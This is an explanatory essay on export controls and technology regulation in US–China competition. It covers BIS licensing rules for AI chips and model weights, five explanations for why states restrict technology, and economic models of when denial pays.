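# Export controls and technology regulation as instruments of international competition

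## What export controls are and how they work

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or sharing them with a foreign person, without government permission. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons. Most current disputes concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Examples include satellites, encryption, semiconductors and, more recently, AI models. The same rule can hold back a rival's military and protect domestic firms, and it is usually hard to tell from the text which aim mattered more to the people who wrote it.

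The United States runs the most far-reaching of these systems through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Act also lets the government list foreign persons and end uses that it considers a threat, and change the rules without first publishing a draft for comment. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the aims Congress set for these powers include human rights and democracy. It also cites the Act's statement that controls coordinated with other countries generally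 work better in the long term than unilateral ones.

The list of controlled chips and the table of countries are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), not in the Act. BIS writes and amends these regulations. Under separate rules, the State Department controls exports of weapons themselves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of nuclear reactor parts.

### A chip sale, step by step

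Suppose an American company wants to sell a few thousand AI chips, processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models, to a locally owned data-centre operator in Malaysia. BIS's *Part 732*, the exporter's guide within the EAR, boils the company's duties down to a few facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (A further heading covers the buyer's other conduct, such as financing a weapons project.)

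An exporter first finds where its item falls on the Commerce Control List. It can classify the item itself or ask BIS, which answers classification requests within 14 days. Misclassifying an item does not excuse an unlicensed export. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence. AI chips above set performance thresholds are listed under entry 3A090.

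Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. Each entry on the list carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a table of countries against reasons, where an X means that the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, the regulations mostly name the destinations directly instead of using the chart. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those destinations. BIS sees a raised risk of diversion in all five. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden user through a permitted buyer or country. The rule also restored licence requirements for three wider groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final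 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One of those groups consists of states under a US arms embargo, including China. If the Malaysian buyer had been the subsidiary of an American firm, the seller could have reported the sale and shipped without a licence.

A company whose sale requires a licence first checks whether a licence exception covers it. If none does, the company applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with other departments. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, BIS considers the application without that presumption. A change of review policy can open or close a market without any change to the control list. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy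 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January. Licences can also carry conditions. One condition in the Federal Register text of that rule requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Export controls depend on who the buyer is as well as where it is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Each entry lists the items that need a licence and the policy BIS uses to judge applications. A listing is therefore a licence requirement, not a ban, though the effect on a supplier is nearly the same when the policy is a presumption of denial.

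Ownership complicates the check. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this rule in November 2025 and a year later prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also has an export control list, and its commerce ministry issues the licences. On 9 November 2026, the day the prolonged US suspension took effect, the ministry prolonged for two months its own suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who tied the decision to trade talks with Washington. Both governments justify these rules by national security, but for the moment they were also bargaining with them.

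Even if the Malaysian operator appears on no list and has no listed owner, the American seller still has to ask what the chips are for. BIS restricts exports for work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, for military-intelligence users in several countries, and for certain supercomputers and chip factories. Some of these end-use and end-user controls cover every item subject to the EAR, so even an office printer can need a licence if a missile programme is buying it. The November 2026 rule added data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another arms-embargoed country. If the operator plans to rent its chips to an AI lab from Beijing, the sale also needs a licence on that ground. If the operator only takes on the Beijing lab a year later, the operator must obtain the licence.

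BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without waiting for a public rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. For goods made abroad, BIS's *Part 734* allows an official to give this notice orally, followed by a written version within two working days. A company notified under the end-use rules while its goods are in transit cannot proceed with the shipment until it has a licence. Competitors may learn of the letter only if the recipient talks about it.

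### Goods made abroad, knowledge released at home

The most advanced AI chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so the shipment in this sale may go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law can still apply in two ways. One is a content test, under which a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed destinations. For some sensitive goods the threshold is zero.

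The foreign direct product rule goes further, because the finished product need not contain anything American. A foreign-made AI chip falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is the product of such technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American tools, so in practice the rule covers almost every AI chip in the world. The version for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide. An exporter of any nationality has to go through the same questions as the American company to determine whether a sale of a chip under the EAR needs a licence.

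Exports can also happen without anything leaving the country. If the chip company shows controlled design technology to an engineer from abroad in its California office, the law treats this as a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the export is treated as going to the country where the engineer most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers technology and source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not object code, the version that machines run. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees are exempt. The rule extends into ordinary research, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and medical and computer firms among the typical holders of these licences.

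### Other ways of regulating technology

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, but a foreign buyer can also obtain technology by acquiring the company that makes it. Investment screening is meant to prevent this. In 2017, after a screening review, President Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker. Some governments now also review investments that their own firms make abroad.

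Import and procurement bans restrict what buyers can purchase. The defence act that contained the Export Control Reform Act also barred US federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. China's unreliable entity list combines several instruments. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes a now-suspended ban on 11 American entities importing, exporting and making new investments in China.

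Restrictions on research and visas, which overlap with export controls, aim to limit the transfer of knowledge through people. A 2020 US proclamation, for instance, barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* traces American attempts to control know-how back to the 1940s and warns that these attempts put pressure on academic freedom and perhaps on the constitutional right to free speech.

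A state usually gains by helping to set technical standards, the shared specifications that let products work together, because a firm that stays away from a standards meeting leaves its rivals to write the specification. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) therefore exempt information released for standards-related activity, so that an American engineer can debate a mobile-phone standard in a meeting that includes a Chinese company on the Entity List.

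### Chips and model weights

AI chips are well suited to export controls. They are physical objects that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them, plus the buildings and power to run them. Few firms can make the chips or the machines used to produce them. As of 2020, companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held nearly two-thirds of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020).

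Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Training it may have cost a fortune, but copying it costs almost nothing. Smugglers have to move more chips to supply more buyers, whereas a single leak of weights can permanently supply everyone who wants them. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) likewise think it may be feasible to control hardware when critical parts have few sources, but expect attempts to deny access to fail when a technology consists almost entirely of software.

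The Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover software that is publicly available without restrictions on sharing it further. A developer can therefore take a model outside the regulations by making it open-weight, which means publishing its weights for anyone to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security added closed weights to the control list in January 2025, but it never enforced the rule and removed the entry in November 2026.

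Still, the contrast between chips and model weights is not absolute. Weights can't be used without computing power, so a state that controls chips also limits how widely a rival can use a copied model. Most customers of the leading AI companies never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on the company's servers, and the company can close their accounts in minutes, though lawyers dispute whether such remote use counts as an export. Chips can also be used remotely, as when a customer in Shenzhen rents processors in Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to bring controls on remote access into line with controls on physical shipments.

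### What denial needs in order to bite

Past experience should keep expectations for export controls modest. Gallagher and colleagues found that after the Cold War, denying states the technology for weapons of mass destruction slowed determined ones but rarely stopped them, and spurred them to develop it at home. This finding may not carry over fully to commercial goods, because governments will accept almost any sacrifice to get a nuclear weapon. Still, delay is probably the right measure of a control, and its length depends on four conditions.

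Export controls need a chokepoint, a stage of supply held by so few producers that the state controlling them can cut others off. The United States had one in commercial nuclear energy in the 1970s, and CNAS credits it with keeping Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities. The United States had no such chokepoint in satellites. American firms' share of the world market fell from about 75% before stricter export rules arrived in 1998 to less than half by 2012. Foreign makers meanwhile advertised satellites free of US-controlled parts. The rules were surely not the only cause of the decline, since other countries' space industries were growing anyway, but 35% of nearly 1,000 respondents to a Commerce Department survey reported losing sales to export controls between 2009 and 2012.

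For controls to work, the target must also be slow to replace a denied item with its own production, other suppliers' goods or weaker versions. Replacement takes longest where production depends on expensive plants and on skills that can't be learned from a manual. In 2020, CNAS still described China's decades of work on semiconductors and jet engines as having made limited progress. But denial itself speeds up the search for substitutes. Huawei set out to build phones without American chips once the controls hit it, and Chinese leaders cited the company's treatment as a reason to push harder for self-reliance.

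Allied agreement matters when a chokepoint spans several countries. In 2002, US congressional auditors judged American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China ineffective, in large part because European and Japanese firms kept selling machines less than two generations behind the best. The standing forum for coordinating controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so governments often bargain outside it. One provision of the EAR gives allies a reason to adopt their own controls. For certain chipmaking equipment bound for advanced production, a foreign-made machine with any controlled US content falls under American control unless the country that first exports it has put it on its own control list. Japan listed equipment of this kind in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, which let both governments keep making the licensing decisions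 themselves.

Enforcement falls largely on private firms, which have to find out who owns their customers and what those customers do with the goods. CNAS considers controls on single companies especially hard to enforce, because a company has many ways to get a technology that has many uses and many sellers. BIS has begun to press governments as well. Countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule may face import restrictions or new licence requirements of their own. Such threats make sense for chips, which have to pass through a country's port. They make less sense for model weights, because a copied file doesn't pass through a port and the owner of the weights may not know for months that a copy exists.

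## Why states restrict technology: five explanations

A country that imposes an export control loses some sales and often some goodwill among allies. Governments have several possible reasons to accept these losses, and American officials may not need a military one. *Playing to Win*, a Duke law note, concludes that US statutes already authorise export controls for non-military competition.

The text of a rule rarely reveals which reason mattered, so it helps to work out what each possible motive would lead a government to do and compare that with what governments did. Five explanations cover most cases. They overlap, and one rule can have supporters who want it for different reasons, but they imply differences in behavior that an outsider can observe, such as whether a government restricts sales to its allies.

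### Keeping ahead of a rival

The relative-power explanation holds that states restrict technology to keep a military and technological lead over a rival. The political scientist Joanne Gowa developed much of the economic reasoning behind it. Trade makes both sides richer, and a richer country can spend more on its armed forces. A company selling to an adversary considers its own profit but not the harm to its country's security. Gowa calls trade's effect on security a security externality. The effect is harmful when the buyer is an adversary and beneficial when the buyer is an ally, so governments should trade freely with allies and limit trade with rivals. Gowa and Mansfield argued in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them. However, Long noted in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (2003) that earlier studies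 disagreed about whether alliances affect trade.

Taken literally, the argument applies to wheat as well as chips, since any gain from trade frees up money for weapons. States seldom restrict trade that broadly. In *Economic Containment*, a history of Western controls on the Soviet bloc, Mastanduno (1993) distinguishes economic warfare, which restricts trade widely to weaken the whole economy behind an adversary's army, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods that would add fairly directly to military strength.

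A government with either aim has little interest in bargaining. *Economic containment as a strategy of Great Power competition* defines containment as the use of economic policy to weaken a state's material capacity for military aggression, not to change its conduct on a particular issue. If that is the aim, a concession on tariffs or fishing rights shouldn't end the controls.

A state also puts security ahead of commerce more readily when its firms are doing well. In *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, Mastanduno (1998) notes that the United States produced 45% of world output in the late 1940s and about 25% by the late 1960s. In the early Cold War, American officials could subordinate trade policy to the contest with Moscow with little complaint at home. As Americans came to see their economy as declining in the 1970s and 1980s, they pressed officials harder to pursue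 economic interests for their own sake.

### Protecting income

According to the economic-rivalry explanation, states restrict technology to shift income, production or market share to their own economy. An export control is usually an odd way to do this, since it takes sales away from a domestic firm. But it can work in industries where experience lowers costs and a newcomer needs years to catch up. In these industries, a government may prolong its own firms' profits by withholding machinery or know-how from foreign competitors.

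The competitor can be a close ally. In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips, and in 1988 Congress gave the government power to block foreign purchases of American companies. The text of the law applied to every country, but in practice the Reagan administration aimed it at Japanese buyers, according to a Phenomenal World review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), a history of US dual-use controls.

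### Using dependence

The leverage explanation holds that states restrict technology to extract concessions from others that depend on them. The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic idea in 1945, drawing on Germany's trade with its weaker eastern neighbours in the 1930s. If one country can replace its trading partner more easily than the partner can replace it, only the first can put pressure on the other by threatening to stop trading. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) models trade in which one country can hold up the other after a dispute breaks out, with power coming from uneven dependence on imports.

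Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to develop hubs, a few firms or institutions through which most of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use to arrange payments abroad. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A state can use a hub on its territory in these ways only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders.

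Chip controls let the US government both monitor sales and block them. BIS can learn from licence applications and customer checks who is buying AI chips and in what quantity, and the foreign direct product rule lets it stop a sale even when the factory is in Taiwan. For AI models, both abilities last only as long as the company keeps the weights on its own servers.

A threat works only if the target believes the controls will end when it complies, so a state that wants concessions has to be willing to sell again. It also has to restrict sales sparingly, because cutting off supply speeds up the target's search for substitutes. The suspensions that Washington and Beijing extended in November 2026 look much more like leverage than containment.

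### Firms, agencies and legislators

The domestic-politics explanation holds that controls follow the interests and struggles of domestic firms, agencies and legislators. The Export Control Act of 1949, the first American peacetime law of its kind, is a good test, and historians disagree about its purpose. Daniels and Krige present it as a product of the Cold War and of a new belief that national security depended on constant technological innovation. According to the review in Phenomenal World, however, congressional records list short supply at home as a purpose ahead of foreign policy and national security. President Truman wanted to keep steel and farm goods in the country to hold down prices. A dispute over edible fats and oils threatened to kill the bill, because a glut of cottonseed oil had depressed prices and southern congressmen wanted to sell the surplus abroad.

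The Soviet Union still mattered, since even the legislators who wanted freer trade did not want it with Russia. But a state can adopt a control to address one problem and later use it for another, so the later use may not show why the control was adopted.

States may also restrict technology because government agencies have their own interests. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Pentagon study led by a Texas Instruments executive, called for stricter control of technology transfers. The reviewer connects the report to the Defense Department's desire for more authority over technologies such as integrated circuits, after the department had lost money and standing following the Vietnam War.

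Institutions also affect which tools a government chooses. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) expect the United States to keep preferring export controls, which the executive can lead, to large-scale industrial policy. They expect China to rely on state-led investment and the EU to try to replace national measures with EU-wide ones. They don't deny that threats from abroad matter, and their account seems to explain the choice of instrument better than the choice of target.

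*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, raises a difficulty with domestic explanations in general. To show that lobbying distorted a policy, one needs some idea of what the country would have done without it. Hawks may win an argument because they are well organised, or because they are right about the threat.

### Keeping dangerous technology scarce

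The danger-limiting explanation is that states restrict technology because its spread to anyone raises the risk of catastrophe or misuse. The model is nuclear non-proliferation, where each new holder of a bomb, even a friendly one, makes an accident, a theft or a war more likely. For this reason, the United States used its position in commercial nuclear energy to pressure Taiwan and South Korea, although neither was a rival.

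Velliet, in *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, finds that after the Cold War American officials treated export controls mainly as a tool of law enforcement and non-proliferation, and later turned them into a strategic instrument against China. The Entity List also changed. BIS created it in 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and gave it its present, much wider scope in 2007.

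Applied to AI chips, the argument is roughly that some future models may help their users build biological weapons or attack power grids, and that a state can limit how many groups are able to build such models by controlling the chips. This would work because training the models takes many chips, which only a few makers produce. Controlling enriched uranium similarly limits how many groups can build a nuclear bomb.

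The many harmless uses of AI chips weaken the analogy with nuclear technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and by integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has a narrow range of uses, so states can let inspectors in without exposing much else. Drones and cyber weapons are both hard to distinguish and widely used, so inspectors would need to see a great deal and would learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper finds that states failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology with both of these traits.

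AI chips and models are probably hard to limit by treaty, as drones are. If so, states that want to limit the danger are left with refusing to sell, which looks the same to the would-be buyer as an attempt to hold it back.

### What makes a technology strategic

A government that has decided to restrict something still has to choose what. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for judging which technologies deserve attention from the top of the state:

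Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

On this account, how strategic a technology is depends on the product of its importance, externality and nationalization. Importance is its economic or military usefulness. Externality measures the costs and benefits that individual firms or branches of the armed forces leave out of their decisions, so that the country handles the technology badly unless someone coordinates them. Nationalization is the degree to which those effects fall on one country rather than equally on its rivals. Because the terms are multiplied, a technology that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but they score zero for externality because almost any country can make or buy them. Published basic science has large benefits that its discoverers can't capture, but it scores zero for nationalization because rivals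 can read it too.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality:

- *Cumulative*: experience or scale builds up high barriers to entry, as with aircraft engines.
- *Infrastructure*: a technology improves many other activities whose gains its makers don't collect, as railways did in the nineteenth century.
- *Dependency*: supply comes from few places, substitutes are scarce and an adversary could cut the buyer off. Before the First World War Chile produced nearly 80% of the world's nitrates, and the British blockade kept them from German explosives factories.

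Chips have all three characteristics. Few firms can afford to stay in the business, better chips improve products ranging from machine tools to radar, and a small group of factories supplies both weapons makers and civilian industry.

Even so, a government may have reason not to restrict these technologies. Chinese buyers' dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment is a reason to cut them off, but the industry's cumulative nature is a reason to sell as much as possible and use the revenue to stay ahead. Ding and Dafoe warn that European and Japanese toolmakers may gain any Chinese customers that American toolmakers lose.

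For model weights, the answer depends on who can access them. Suppose a leading closed model scores 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.9 for nationalization, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is about 0.65. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is as useful as before, but rivals share the benefit. If that lowers nationalization to 0.1, the product drops to about 0.07.

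Dependency also works differently for weights than for chips. It applies to things a country must keep buying, which is why Ding and Dafoe exclude nuclear weapons and stealth technology. A copied set of weights is similar to those, because the holder doesn't need to keep buying it. Access to a model on someone else's servers is more like oil, because the supplier can stop it at any time.

The formula can also give a low score to a dangerous technology. If an AI model's weights would help anyone who has them make a pathogen, the harm may fall on every country alike. Nationalization is then close to zero, and so is the strategic score. Ding and Dafoe's scheme treats damage to the ozone layer the same way. A government could still have excellent reasons to keep such weights from spreading, so controls on a technology that gives no country an advantage over another would be evidence for the danger-limiting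 explanation.

The theory describes what governments should treat as strategic, but governments often misjudge this. In 1986 the US Commerce Department reported an alarming trade deficit in high-tech industries, but its category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985–88 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. The government also overlooked goods that were strategic. When Avtex, a clothing-fibre company, announced in 1988 that it was closing, the Pentagon discovered that nobody else made the rayon it needed for missiles and rockets. So whether an item was on a control list is weak evidence of whether it was strategic.

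### Telling civilian from military use

Ding and Dafoe's formula ranks technologies, but it explains less about why a government would sell an item to a country for twenty years and then stop. Kot's thesis addresses that question and comes closest to a general theory of technology restriction under rivalry.

Kot starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another feeling less safe. When a state can't tell what another will do with the dual-use technology it acquires, it tends to assume the worst. Earlier writers attributed this uncertainty to the technology, and Kot argues that it also depends on the country acquiring it. Outsiders look at whether companies there can refuse the government, and at whether civilian and military industry share technology, staff and factories. A foreign government can restrict individual companies if only a few blur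 the line between civilian and military work, but it restricts the whole country if the blurring seems systematic. Kot's two hypotheses are that US controls become stricter as Chinese business looks more subordinate to the state, and as China's civilian and military sectors look more integrated.

The history broadly fits this explanation. The United States had a total embargo on Mao's China, where the state ran the economy and defence dominated it. It loosened controls in the reform era, as private business grew and state firms turned into corporations. US rules in the 1990s relied on distinguishing civilian from military buyers. From 1996, an American firm could sell a Chinese civilian customer a computer of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but the limit for a military customer was 2,000 million. As late as 2020, about 98% of the $22.6 billion in controlled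 dual-use exports to China went without a licence.

Under Xi Jinping the Chinese government has promoted "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. Kot used a language model to sort the reasons given in Entity List notices. Between May 2019 and March 2025 the number of Chinese entries listed for supporting the military rose from 132 to 712, an increase that made up about two-thirds of all new Chinese entries. In October 2022 the United States began restricting advanced chip exports to China as a whole.

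This explanation fits the history less well than it first appears. President Nixon lifted the embargo on non-strategic goods in 1971, when Mao was still in power and the Chinese economy was no more transparent than before. But Washington now wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the United States even supplied China with torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. As Kot acknowledges, a state that is deliberately selling to the military doesn't need to distinguish civilian from military use. The distinction became important only after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and the Soviet collapse had ended the partnership.

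Concern for exports is a competing explanation for the loose controls of the 1990s. European governments were reluctant to give up sales to China, so if the United States had refused an order, another supplier would often have filled it. In Washington, the "Run Faster" coalition argued that US security depended on healthy technology firms, which needed exports. Chinese reforms made that position easier to defend, but Washington might have adopted it without them.

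The evidence on recent years is better, but Kot measures American perceptions partly by the reasons American officials published, and officials publish reasons they can defend. The original notice on Huawei mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, but Kot thinks pressure for trade concessions also played a part. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Hesai, got the Pentagon to remove them from a separate list of military companies by bringing legal challenges.

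American worry about Chinese civilian firms' military work had some basis in AI but was exaggerated elsewhere. According to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production in 2016. But researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 and found that private technology companies made up about 61% of the known suppliers.

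Kot also cites research that finds government and private business more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese. Yet Japan and Germany don't cut off the United States, presumably because they don't expect to fight it, so low distinguishability is not enough to cause restrictions. It is best understood as an addition to the relative-power explanation. Once two states regard each other as rivals, it helps explain how wide the controls are, and in particular why a government gives up on listing companies and restricts a whole country. It matters a great deal for AI because the same chips and model weights can serve a hospital or a missile programme, and nothing about them shows which.

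### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to see if each motive were the main one.

| Explanation | Who is the target? | What is on the list? | Do allies escape? | What would end the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative power | Military rivals, especially rising ones | Whatever adds most to military strength or a long-term technological lead | Yes, if they don't pass the items on | An end to the rivalry |
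| Economic rivalry | Countries whose firms compete in the same industry | Know-how and machinery that would help competitors; finished goods stay on sale | No | Home firms losing more from missed sales than they gain from weaker competitors |
| Leverage | Countries that depend on the supplier and are in a dispute with it | Items that are hard to replace, military or not | Only while there is no dispute | A concession |
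| Domestic politics | Whomever influential groups at home want to restrict | Items whose makers have little influence, with exemptions for those who have more | It depends on who has influence | A change of government, agency or lobby, with no change abroad |
| Danger-limiting | Anyone who might misuse or lose the technology | Items needed to cause great harm, even if they give no country an advantage | No, unless they accept safeguards | Reliable safeguards, or evidence that the danger is small |

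Some observations separate the explanations better than others. Any government may drop a control once the target has found substitutes, so a repeal on that ground is weak evidence of why the control was imposed. A repeal in return for soybean purchases is strong evidence that the state did not expect the item to help a rival win a war, since it would be foolish to trade such an item for farm sales. The treatment of allies is also useful evidence, although a state pursuing relative power may require licences for exports to friendly countries simply to prevent diversion. If an ally can escape the requirement by promising not to resell, that suggests the state is pursuing relative power, whereas having to show that it will use the technology safely suggests the state is trying to limit danger.

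Who gains from a control is a poor guide to why it exists. In 1986 the United States got Japan and other countries to limit their machine tool exports to the American market. American toolmakers stood to gain, but Ding and Dafoe argue that the main cause was concern for the defence industry. The toolmakers were too numerous and scattered to lobby well, and their workers could find other jobs fairly easily.

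### Looser rules at home

Rivalry may also push governments to place fewer restrictions on their own developers. Suppose safety testing delays each new AI model by three months. A government that waives the tests gains three months on its rival, while other countries bear part of the risk of an accident. The rival can reason in the same way, so both may end up without tests even if each would have preferred that both keep them. Kot worries that states under competitive pressure might send untested AI weapons into battle and raise the risk of unintended escalation. American policy moved towards fewer restrictions in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. An order issued three days later made "global AI dominance" the goal.

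The main reply is that governments have their own reasons to regulate, and a rival's progress doesn't remove them. China introduced a series of AI rules while it was trying to catch up with the United States. Kot cites research by Matt Sheehan that traces those rules to exchanges among people inside and outside the party-state. Bradford and colleagues argue more generally that domestic political and commercial pressures restrain the contest over technology. Companies that dislike safety rules for commercial reasons also have a strong incentive to bring up China, so some of the loosening attributed to rivalry may result from lobbying.

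The reply shows that rivalry doesn't automatically lead to deregulation, but not that the pressure to deregulate is weak. Many of China's rules concern what chatbots may say about politics, and a government can be strict about that while being lax about catastrophic accidents.

A state's domestic rules are further evidence of its motive. A state that mainly fears its rival has reason to tighten export controls and loosen domestic rules, since both widen its lead, whereas one that mainly fears the technology should restrict its own companies as well. If a government bars foreigners from a model on grounds of danger but lets domestic firms release equally capable models without testing them, danger was probably not its main reason.

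## When denial pays: economic models and evidence from firms

A government that refuses to sell a technology gives up income now in the hope of slowing a rival down. A small formula, meant only as an illustration, sets out what has to be true for this to pay:

Net gain = vT(1 − a) − L − R

T is the number of years denial would set the rival back if the rival could not get around the control, and v is the value of each year of delay to the country imposing the control. The rival avoids a share a of that delay, between 0 and 1, through substitution and diversion. L is the loss to the imposing country's own exporters, and R is the cost of retaliation.

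Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of delay is worth $20 billion (v), the controls initially delay the rival by three years (T), exporters lose $15 billion (L) and retaliation costs $10 billion (R). If the rival undoes 30% of the delay (a = 0.3), the remaining delay is worth $42 billion and the country gains a net $17 billion. If the rival undoes 70%, the remaining delay is worth $18 billion and the country loses a net $7 billion. The country breaks even when a = 1 − (L + R)/vT, which is about 58% here.

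The value of a year's delay matters just as much, and nobody can observe it. If a year were worth $100 billion, the same control would be worth its cost until the rival had undone about 92% of the delay. People who agree on all the facts about smuggling and lost sales can therefore still disagree about whether a control is worthwhile.

The quantities also affect each other. A stricter control may raise *T*, but it costs exporters more and gives the rival a stronger reason to look for substitutes. Part of the argument for selling China weaker chips is that the sales keep *a* low. Exporters that lose revenue may also cut their research, which would shorten the lead the control is meant to protect. Because *a* probably grows as the rival learns, early results make denial look better than it is.

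### Gaining from damage to a rival's industry

Denial might benefit a country economically even if it did nothing for security. That would surprise most economists, because a country pays less for goods it already imports when the foreign industry making them becomes more productive. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) identifies an exception. It defines sabotage as any measure that lowers foreign productivity, such as cutting off a chip industry's equipment and staff.

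The basic model has two countries, Home and Foreign, with labour as the only input. Each good comes from whichever country can make it more cheaply, and wages adjust until trade balances. Suppose Home damages Foreign's ability to make a good that Home imports. If the damage is slight, Foreign is still the cheaper producer, so Home keeps importing the good, pays more for it and ends up poorer.

If the damage is complete, production moves to Home. The good then costs more, because Home is less efficient at making it. But the extra demand for Home's workers raises their wages relative to wages in Foreign, which makes Home's other imports more affordable. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, meaning the amount of imports that a country's exports can buy.

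Each unit of spending that moves home brings a gain of 1/[(1 + θ)(1 − m)], where m is the share of imports in Home's spending and θ, the trade elasticity, measures how strongly trade shifts when relative costs change. It also brings a loss equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of Home's cost to Foreign's old cost. If two equal countries each import half of what they use and θ is 4, the gain is 0.4. Home then benefits from wrecking the foreign industry only if it can make the good for less than about 49% more than Foreign did.

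Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman then estimated the effect for semiconductors, using a version of the model in which American and foreign chips are imperfect substitutes. The United States imports 57% of its chips, other countries import 9% of theirs from the United States, and chips account for 0.5% of consumption. The elasticity of substitution is 3.22, so a 1% rise in the relative price of foreign chips cuts their relative sales by about 3.2%. They tried values of 2 and 4 for θ, the ends of the conventional range. Partial damage to foreign chipmaking lowers US real income, while complete damage raises it. By contrast, a tariff below the ideal level is still better than none.

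With these figures and θ at 2, their formula implies that US income stays below its level before the damage until American production replaces roughly 70% of chip imports. With θ at 4, the share is about 97%. Even replacing all chip imports adds only about 0.2% to real income in the first case and 0.02% in the second.

"Foreign" here means every country except the United States. China had 22% of the world chip market, so destroying its industry alone would probably leave the United States short of the break-even point, especially if Taiwanese and South Korean factories took over the orders. The United States would have to cripple its allies' chipmakers as well to gain income. The model also leaves out learning from experience, which would strengthen the case for damaging a rival's chipmakers, and retaliation, which would weaken it. Even with these omissions, raising American income looks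 like a poor reason to deny China chip technology.

Lam and Santacreu reach a similar view using a different approach in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*. In their model, firms license technology abroad, and political distance between two countries raises the risk that a licensee will break the contract. They find that governments have no motive to impose export controls in a benchmark where they care only about consumption.

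### Security that nobody pays exporters for

Gowa pointed out that firms leave security out of their decisions, so if the case for denial rests mostly on security, a government has to step in. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, finds a similar externality in investment, because companies earn no market return from making their country harder to threaten.

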